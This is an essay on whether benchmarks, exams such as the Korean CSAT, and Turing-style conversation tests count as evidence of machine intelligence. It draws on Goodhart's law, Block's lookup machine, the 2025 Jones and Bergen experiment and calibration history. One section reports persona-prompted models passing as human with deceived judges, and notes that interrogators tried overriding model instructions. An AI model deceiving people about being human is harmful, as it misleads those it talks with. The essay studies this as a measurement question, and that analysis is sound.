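# Benchmarks and behavioural tests as evidence of machine intelligence: Goodhart and calibration arguments

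## From a test score to a claim about intelligence

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most of the public evidence that machines are intelligent consists of benchmark scores, exam results, conversations with human judges and, lately, solutions to open mathematical problems. All of this evidence is behavioural, meaning that someone gives a machine a task and draws a conclusion about the machine from its output. How far such conclusions hold is a measurement question, which psychologists have faced with humans since Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905.

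In November 2026, a reporter for The Korea Times gave three AI products the English reading and mathematics papers of the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), South Korea's university entrance exam. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 questions right. The free version of Perplexity got 71, and the free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions and 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The comparison was not controlled, since settings and tool use differed, and Jung concludes only that AI can match the accuracy of top students and work far faster.

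Others have drawn a much larger conclusion from results of this kind. Nine months before the Korean exam, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. Johnson, writing for their university, describes their evidence in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a machine needs to pass for a person over text in Alan Turing's imitation game. The second is gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have cleared the first two tiers, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar suggestion about one model, GPT-6 Astra. He expects people to look back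 and date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about the time of its release, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### The steps of the inference

Spelled out for Opus 5.5, the route from exam to conclusion passes through four claims:

1. It answered these 74 questions correctly.
2. It would answer similar questions correctly.
3. It has the abilities the exam is for: reading English, doing school mathematics.
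4. It is generally intelligent.

Only the first item in the list is an observation. Each step down the list requires an assumption beyond the score itself, and most disputes about machine intelligence are about these assumptions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where a measurement M on a set of models F, combined with assumptions A, yields an inference I.

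Statisticians understand fairly well how to generalise from these questions to similar ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are jointly sufficient. The model must be independent of the questions, which rules out training on them; the questions must be independent random draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. The CSAT largely meets the first condition because the paper was new, though earlier years' papers may well have been in the training data. It meets the second less well, since examiners choose questions deliberately. The sample is also small, at 74 questions, so a model that gets 4 percent of such questions wrong would still answer them all correctly about one time in twenty.

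A single sitting of the CSAT also cannot show whether a model would get the same question right every time. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which came out the same month, tests whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The best model scored 92.4 percent for getting easy questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

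It is also unclear what counts as "similar" test data. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. In 2019 another team built a new test set following the original procedure, and models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how good any model is.

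The next step is to infer ability from performance. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets a system do well across a range of information-processing tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses mazes to show how an ability differs from a score. A success rate of 80 percent depends on how hard the mazes were, but the size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve is a property of the system and doesn't change if the test uses easier mazes. Evaluators can't read such a property directly from a percentage, because every task draws on several abilities at once.

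The Korean results are a small example of this problem. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not recover a chart and a function graph from the PDF files, so its score of 71 reflects document handling as well as mathematics. Opus 5.5, by its own account, checked two probability answers with a program that listed every possible combination. Both answers were correct, but a student in the exam hall has no such program and has to find an argument, so the same mark on the same question can be evidence of different abilities.

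### Constructs, proxies and calibration

Mathematical ability and intelligence are constructs, properties that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure with a tape. An exam score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that testers use in place of the construct.

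Calibration means establishing how an instrument's readings relate to what it measures. One can calibrate a kitchen scale with an object known to weigh one kilogram, but tests of reasoning have no equivalent reference. Psychologists developed standards for this situation, based on construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), researchers who design benchmarks for language models have so far largely ignored these standards.

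Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to describe a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 percent are right. ChatGPT showed a crude form of this on the CSAT when it marked 12 mathematics answers as unconfirmed and got 32 of the remaining 34 right. This is useful to anyone relying on the answers. But calibration arguments about machine intelligence concern the test, and the model's confidence has no bearing on whether the mathematics paper measures reasoning when a chatbot takes it.

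### Three working definitions of intelligence

The last step, from particular abilities to general intelligence, depends on how one defines intelligence. Three definitions dominate the debate, and they differ on how strongly a perfect exam score supports a claim of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They found an individual dealing with an environment, a goal at which it can succeed or fail, and enough novelty that it has to learn. Their summary: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact they model any task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations and a numerical reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

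$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is the set of all computable environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. The weights favour simple environments: one that needs ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1024 as much. Nothing in the formula refers to the agent's insides, so a system that succeeds by brute search gets full credit.

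Under this definition, evidence of intelligence is reward earned across a large and varied sample of environments, and an entrance exam covers only a small part of such a sample. Nobody can compute the measure itself, because no procedure finds K(μ) in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly.

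In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it has. On this definition, a more intelligent system gains more competence from the same built-in knowledge and experience, over some range of tasks, allowing for how far those tasks differ from what it has already met. Chollet reasons that a person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, since no one is born knowing the game, and could have learned many other things the same way. A chess program need not have such an ability, because its programmers can write the skill in or a training process can supply it through enough examples. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public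 getting access to it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a derivative to distinguish skill from intelligence. A system's score at time t, S(t), represents its skill, while intelligence is closer to S′(t), the rate at which the score rises with experience. People have roughly similar starting points, so ranking them by score also roughly ranks them by rate of learning. Computer systems do not share a starting point, so a program that learns nothing may still score highly.

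Evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense therefore has to include both performance on tasks the developers did not foresee and an account of the knowledge and data that went into the system. ARC-AGI, the benchmark that grew out of Chollet's paper, is an attempt at such a test. A perfect CSAT score is close to worthless as evidence of this kind if there is no record of how much exam material the model trained on. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task is all one wants. By contrast, Johnson summarises Chen and colleagues as treating speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of its definition.

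The third definition is human-like breadth of competence. An early argument of this type, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), rested on GPT-4's success with novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, made the standard more precise by requiring an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from test results, and adapts human test batteries to AI systems. The paper's website weights ten components at 10 percent each and scores GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57 percent. Both models, now old, were strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories.

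In March 2026, Snyder, Goodman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different division into ten faculties. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* describes their protocol: run the system on tasks kept out of its training data, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty.

Scores on two exam papers are direct but limited evidence of breadth. People who agree that breadth matters can still reach opposite verdicts, because they differ on how much of it to require. The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues requires parity with humans across the whole profile of abilities, so a model that cannot store long-term memories falls short even if it wins olympiads. Chen and colleagues ask for strong performance in several domains and point out that no individual human masters every task. Part of the disagreement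 over whether AGI has arrived is about which requirement to use, and further exam results will not settle that part.

### How much a pass is worth

Wang concludes that each test provides evidence about intelligence, but none is conclusive on its own. The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a result provides. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

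Suppose a test is for some ability, and one in five of the systems that take it has that ability. Capable systems pass with probability 0.9. Incapable ones pass with probability 0.1, by luck or by some trick. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.1 = 9. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

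Counting systems gives the same answer. Out of 100 systems, 20 have the ability and 18 of those pass; 80 lack it and 8 of those pass. So 18 of the 26 passes come from systems with the ability. A pass raises the probability that a system has the ability from 0.2 to about 0.69, which is a large increase, but there is still nearly a one in three chance that it doesn't.

The result depends far more on how often incapable systems pass than on how often capable ones do. If every capable system passed, the probability would rise only from 0.69 to 0.71. If incapable systems passed one time in a hundred, it would rise to 0.96, and if they passed half the time, it would fall to 0.31. If they passed as often as capable systems, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the probability at 0.2, however impressive the score looked. The formula does not include how hard people find the test.

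Chollet's chess argument can be put in terms of rates. Hardly anyone without general intelligence plays chess at a high level, but many machines without it do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, make much the same point about IQ tests, which rest on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose programs for common IQ questions. When a student gets a perfect CSAT score, long experience of students gives us some idea of how often those with and without the relevant ability do so. For Opus 5.5, we would need to know how often a system without that ability scores 74 out of 74.

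Calibration arguments concern how anyone could know these pass rates for machines, since finding them seems to require another way to tell which systems have the ability. Goodhart arguments are named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to these arguments, incapable systems pass more often once developers build and select systems to pass.

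## What a conversation test can show

Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, is the oldest well-known proposal for testing machine intelligence by behaviour. As Kaas (2023) describes it in *Transcendence*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to pass for her. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's place. In the version that became standard, the Turing test, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

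Turing chose conversation because an interrogator can bring up nearly any subject. He did not require a machine to fool the interrogator every time. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

### Definition or evidence

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with the question of whether they could play this game well. Many readers have taken him to be defining intelligence as passing the test. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, points out that this definition would make the test infallible. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason.

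Defining intelligence as passing a conversation test also makes it depend on how gullible the judges are. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitates a psychotherapist by spotting keywords. If someone types a sentence containing "father", it can reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" A version of it fits in 200 lines of code. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

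Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, instead read a pass as inductive evidence of thinking. We infer that other people think from how they behave, and a machine's conversation can support the same kind of inference. According to Kaas, Moor accepted that examining the machine's inner workings might overturn this conclusion, but denied that we need to examine them before drawing it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Turing also cared about what intelligence is, and that Moor's reading leaves it as an unspecified property indicated by success in the game. This may well be right about Turing, but it does not affect whether a pass is evidence. On the evidential reading, the question is how often a machine without intelligence would pass, as in the previous section.

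### Block's look-up machine

Block's main argument grants the test every advantage. Suppose that judges never make mistakes, and that a machine counts as intelligent only if it can respond sensibly to whatever an interrogator might say, including all the things nobody happens to say. He then describes a machine that meets this standard:

1. Fix the length of the test at an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time.
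2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. In principle, a very large team of programmers could list them all, perhaps by writing down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Store the list in the machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds a string that begins with A and types out its next sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B, C, types out the fourth sentence, and so on.
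4. This machine has a sensible reply to anything, so its success is not luck.
5. All it ever does is search a list. Block's verdict is that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

If the verdict is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation while only one of them is intelligent. Conversational ability alone would then not be enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its behaviour would also matter.

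Block thinks a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, so he rejects the objection that any computer program merely displays its programmers' intelligence. If the look-up machine makes a clever pun, however, some programmer thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block rules out only one kind of process, a trivial search through an enormous memory. He doesn't require machines to work as people do, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds run on different principles.

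### Why nobody could build it

The list would have to be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 250-word strings is

$$10{,}000^{250} = (10^4)^{250} = 10^{1000}$$

and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, which a judge is unlikely to type, but leaving them out doesn't help much. A standard estimate puts the information in English text at about five bits per word, which still gives 2^1250, or about 10^376, plausible strings of that length. At normal speaking speed, 250 words take little more than a minute.

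*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) calculates how long a conversation must be before no lookup table that fits in the universe could cover the possibilities. Shieber assumes the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, a limit he considers far too generous, and gets about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If that limit were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the length would rise only to about 800 words.

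Size alone does not complete the argument, because a machine that had stored only the questions a judge was actually going to ask would need very little memory. Shieber therefore needs a way to get from the conversations that took place to the ones that could have. He borrows it from interactive proofs, a technique in computer science in which a verifier puts random challenges to a prover until bluffing becomes hopelessly unlikely. Suppose a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations. The probability that it nonetheless does well in more than three quarters of k conversations drawn at random is below

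$$e^{-k/16}$$

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of all possible conversations. No table could hold all the replies, so the machine must be producing them in some more compact way.

The argument depends on the judge asking questions the machine's makers could not predict. If the judge sticks to topics the machine handles well, the transcript looks impressive but proves nothing. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". He also gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other.

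Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be impossibly large, and he estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings. He answers that a definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so a merely conceivable machine can refute it. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable and that the test therefore fails as a logical guarantee. I think this leaves them little to dispute on this point, because a machine that no judge will ever meet can refute the definition while barely weakening the test as evidence of intelligence.

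### Which compact processes count

Shieber's reply rules out one bad explanation of a pass, but it does not show that the remaining explanations all involve intelligence. He says that some other argument against the test might succeed. ELIZA is also compact, and Block suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble, might manage with a modest table and ELIZA's tricks.

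Block also describes far more elaborate machines that are still compact, because they don't need a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. One computes the path of every particle in your body to find out what you would type. Others simulate your neurons or apply a complete theory of your psychology. Block called all of these "arguably" unintelligent, though Shieber reports that he later thought this went too far. Block thinks an intelligent process needs a certain "richness" of information processing, but he admits that he can't say much about what that is.

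Language models are one of these unsettled cases. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's arithmetic, a lookup table of that size could cover only the first eight or nine words of a conversation, so the model can't be getting through five minutes of open conversation by looking up the whole exchange. It might still rely heavily on stored phrases and patterns, which the calculation doesn't address.

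### The 2025 experiment

For decades no machine came close to passing a conversation test, so the question of what a pass would show was hypothetical. *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (Moor, 2001) concluded from a contest held in 2000 that Turing's prediction had failed. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 percent of games, against 66 percent for actual humans.

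In a later study by the same researchers, each judge talked to either a machine or a person, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen then switched to the three-party format, in which the judge compares a machine directly with a person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as the judge. The judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

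GPT-4.5 and Llama each played under two prompts. The basic prompt was an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, with background such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much. ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older model, served as baselines. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine over the person.

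| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate of 50 percent could mean that the machine is convincing or that the interrogators aren't paying attention. The study included ELIZA to distinguish between these explanations. Interrogators usually identified it as a machine, so they could detect a poor imitation. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won significantly more than 50 percent of the time in both groups, which is a clear pass by the usual standard and well above what Turing predicted.

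It is much less clear that the interrogators were judging intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most common reasons they gave for their choices concerned style, such as a typo. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators who picked a witness as the human for not knowing something were among the most accurate.

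Adding a persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 percent, although its knowledge and capacity to reason stayed the same. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that cannot follow even a simple argument. A measure of intelligence should not vary this much with the persona a model adopts, and it should score GPT-4o above ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly, but they argue that superficial tricks can't explain the result, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person to win. I doubt this follows when the whole exchange is about eight messages long, since a convincing manner may be all that decides it. They argue more convincingly that it makes no difference whether the model or the prompt deserves the credit. Giving ELIZA the same page of instructions would do nothing,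 because a system has to understand instructions, at least in a practical sense, to turn them into a consistent character who can respond to whatever a stranger says.

### The test as a target

Kaas argues that the Turing test has been undermined by Goodhart's law. His example is someone who judges a bedroom's tidiness by the clothes on the floor, then tidies it by gluing them to the ceiling. Researchers wanted an intelligent machine, and conversation was a way to check for one. Once passing became the goal, the easiest way to pass was to fool the judge. ELIZA played a therapist, who can answer any question with another question. PARRY, a program from 1971, imitated a paranoid patient, so its strange replies seemed in character.

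Both programs relied on shortcuts long before the Loebner Prize, the main contest that rewarded such tricks. The contest began in 1990 and offered money for the most humanlike program. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) complained that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

The 2025 experiment is a better example of the effect of optimising for a target. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study, then chose their persona prompt based on which combinations fooled people most. This was a reasonable way to find out whether any current system could pass, and they tested the winners on new participants, so the 73 percent is not a statistical fluke. But they had selected for being mistaken for a human, and the winning prompt told the model not to show wide knowledge, which would hurt its performance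 on an intelligence test.

Kaas still defends the test. He thinks a pass is evidence of conversational intelligence, though later findings could overturn that conclusion. He wants many long conversations on varied topics, because a serious interrogator with enough time would expose ELIZA or PARRY. He also wants separate tests for other abilities, such as moving around in the physical world.

### Passing relative to a judge

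If so much depends on the interrogator, perhaps anyone who claims a machine is intelligent should specify which one. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) build this into a definition in *Pseudointelligence*, by analogy with pseudorandomness. A coin toss is random enough to settle who goes first in a game if the person calling it can rely only on eyesight, but not if that person has sensors and a computer that can calculate how the coin will land. Murty and colleagues argue that a model is likewise only ever intelligent enough for a given class of evaluators.

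In their framework a capability, μ, is a standard of acceptable answers to a set of questions. An evaluator e questions either a model g or the real capability, without knowing which, and accepts if it takes what it is questioning for the real thing. The evaluator can tell them apart, to within a margin ε, if

$$\left|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\right| > \varepsilon$$

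The term "pseudointelligent" applies to a learning procedure rather than a single model, because the definition treats intelligence as the ability to learn. A procedure is pseudointelligent relative to a class of evaluators and a range of capabilities if, for each capability, it very probably produces a model that the evaluator can't distinguish from the real capability. The evaluator can also learn from examples of the capability.

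The win rates in the table show why it helps to name the evaluators. Llama with the persona prompt won 65 percent of its games against Prolific workers and 45 percent against undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about it. Both groups faced the same model, with prompts that differed only in background details.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 percent of games and chose the actual human in the other 27 percent. Applied to this three-party game, the formula gives a gap of 46 points, so the two were distinguishable. Someone who knew about the bias could have chosen whichever witness seemed less human as the real person and been right 73 percent of the time. By this standard Llama, with a gap of 12 points, imitated a person better.

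Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who put more resources into a model should also put more into evaluating it. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 test, the interrogators were untrained and had five minutes. The most accurate ones said something bizarre to see what would happen, or tried to override the model's instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that others might learn to do the same.

The definition does not address Block's objection, and isn't meant to. His look-up machine would fool every evaluator who stopped within an hour. Anyone who thinks there is a further fact about whether the machine is intelligent will want to know more than which judges it can fool.

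### What a pass is worth now

A pass like GPT-4.5's is good evidence that a system can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat, which matters a great deal for fraud and for jobs that consist of such chats. It is also good evidence against the crudest explanations, since storing a reply to every possible conversation is physically impossible and ELIZA, which relies on keyword tricks, lost badly. I think it is weak evidence of general intelligence. A system could be fluent and consistent in character but poor at sustained reasoning, and very little in these conversations would have revealed that weakness. Even Chen and colleagues, who believe language models have general intelligence, put adequate conversation in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence.

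Failure is now even weaker evidence about a machine's intelligence, because a machine can reveal itself by answering a hard question instantly and correctly. As it gets better at many things, it must conceal more of its ability in order to pass. Turing noted the reverse case, that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. He treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

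Passing a longer test with expert, well-paid interrogators would be stronger evidence of broad abilities, because fewer systems that lack them would pass. But a machine doesn't need to imitate a human to show whether it can reason. It is simpler to set it hard problems and mark the answers, as exams and benchmarks do, provided someone can establish what the marks measure.

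## How a test is calibrated when nothing else measures the same thing

To measure how often incapable systems pass a test, researchers must first identify those systems some other way, and if they could already do that reliably, they would hardly need the test. Replacing the test with a better standard leaves the same problem, because that standard needs checking too. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" for the attempt to justify every standard by a more ultimate one.

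Intelligence is not the only quantity with this problem. Temperature had it as well, and physicists got out of it.

### How thermometers became trustworthy

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of that name by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, lays out the difficulty in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
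3. This requires a law that gives X for every value of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. To test the law we would have to know both Y and X, and X is what we are trying to find out.

With reasoning ability as X and a benchmark score as Y, the steps need no other change.

Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on the glass and divided the space between them evenly. That gives the right temperature only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C, so at most one of them could be right.

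In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of water at freezing and boiling point. On his scale, which ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling, the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Deciding between the theories would have required a thermometer that everyone already trusted.

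In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by setting aside the search for the true temperature and checking something easier, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. He called this property comparability. Mercury thermometers lacked it, because their readings varied with the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another read 354°C. By contrast, two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

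The test needs almost no theory of heat. It rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same oven disagree, we can tell that at least one is wrong even if we don't know how hot the oven is.

Agreement between instruments does not prove that they are right. Thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would be perfectly comparable. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* credits Regnault only with showing that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals. He was also lucky to get a clear result, because he could not have used comparability to choose between several types of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with one another.

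Regnault's air thermometer contained mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for a small amount of air in its thin tubes. The NYU notes explain that he could legitimately use these flawed instruments to build a better one because any error in this correction would barely affect the final reading, and because he judged the finished instrument by its consistency.

In 1854 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, gave temperature a theoretical definition based on the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. Nobody could build such an engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the same temperature. To correct for the behaviour of real gases, he needed to know how much they warm or cool when they expand, and measuring that took a thermometer. The method was still circular, but less seriously so, because a slightly wrong thermometer yields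 a slightly wrong correction, and experimenters can then repeat the measurement with the corrected instrument. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration.

Ordinary thermometers could not survive very high temperatures, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of kilns from how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang finds these methods no better established than Wedgwood's, except that they agreed with each other. Testers are in a similar position when they take a measure that works on people and apply it to machines.

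### Can anyone calibrate a test for a mind?

The most developed version of this argument about minds concerns consciousness. In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen, and participants say what it was and whether they saw it or guessed. Researchers want to know whether such reports show what participants consciously saw. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2021), Michel answers two arguments that researchers can never find out.

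Elizabeth Irvine argues that checking a method requires a second method for detecting the same thing. Researchers treat people's own reports as the only valid way to detect consciousness, so they have nothing to compare the reports with, and preferring one kind of report to another is arbitrary. A second argument, based on Eric Schwitzgebel's description of introspection as "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", is that the process is too tangled for anyone to model, so researchers cannot correct for errors in reports by studying how people produce them.

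Michel thinks the first argument wrongly assumes that the second method must itself be accurate. The earliest temperature instruments could be checked only against human sensation, which everyone knew was unreliable. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The new instruments agreed with sensation in ordinary cases, where people had reason to trust it, and they gave a single reading for the lukewarm water, where sensation was contradictory. Scientists could therefore show that the instruments were an improvement on sensation without already having an accurate standard.

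In reply to the second argument, Michel says that researchers need to model only errors that push results in a consistent direction, since random errors tend to cancel out over many trials. His example is an experiment by Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan, in which people judged whether a string of letters was a word and then bet either £5 or 50p on being right. A high bet is supposed to show that they saw the letters clearly, but people who hate losing money may bet low even when they are fairly sure. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor and a loss-averse bettor would each behave, and found that their participants bet like the loss-averse one. Other researchers then designed versions of the test in which nobody could lose money.

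Both replies also apply to tests of intelligence. A tester can work out what scores a system would get if it relied on some trick, and then look for that pattern. The lukewarm bucket also has a rough equivalent. If a model solves a problem but fails it when it is slightly reworded, a single result from that test is a poor guide to whether the model can solve such problems, and the tester can see this without knowing how intelligent the model is. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam applies a check of this kind.

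The weak point of Michel's method is its starting standard, because the method needs a range of cases in which a crude judgement is usually right. Our impressions of other people's intelligence are probably right often enough, but the history of ELIZA suggests that our impressions of chatbots are not.

Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, explain why indicators of consciousness that work in humans may not work in machines. Most indicators come from comparing conscious and unconscious processing within humans, who are all conscious in general. The difference between a human and a thing with no consciousness at all could be quite unlike the difference between those two kinds of processing. They compare this to looking for the signs of life by studying living and dead animals. Dead animals decompose and rocks don't, but it would be a mistake to conclude that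 rocks are alive.

An exam developer may make the same mistake by comparing strong students with weak ones. The questions that separate those two groups may not separate a student from a machine with no understanding of the subject. For example, weak students tend to know few facts, while a machine might know nearly all of them and be unable to use them.

Browning and Veit argue that we can justify applying some human indicators to other animals because we share ancestors and much of our anatomy with them, but we share neither with machines. Agreement among indicators doesn't help if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Browning and Veit therefore recommend several lines of evidence that depend on different assumptions, so that one error is unlikely to affect them all.

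Intelligence is easier to test for than consciousness in one respect. Consciousness is private, so behaviour can only be a sign of it, but Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. On their definition, a test that samples goals widely enough measures part of intelligence directly. If intelligence instead lies in how a system learns or produces its answers, scores are only a sign of it, and Browning and Veit's warnings apply fully.

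### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this circularity when they began to measure traits for which no outside standard seemed good enough. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on the problem between 1950 and 1954, and Cronbach and Meehl, both members, published the classic account of its solution, construct validity. An employer who wants to know whether a test predicts sales can compare scores with sales, and an examiner can define a body of material and sample questions from it. Construct validity is for cases where neither a single outcome nor a list of topics adequately defines what the test is meant to measure.

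Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test X. Scores on it correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. More evidence helps to decide:

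- X correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers say he is.
- It correlates at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire.
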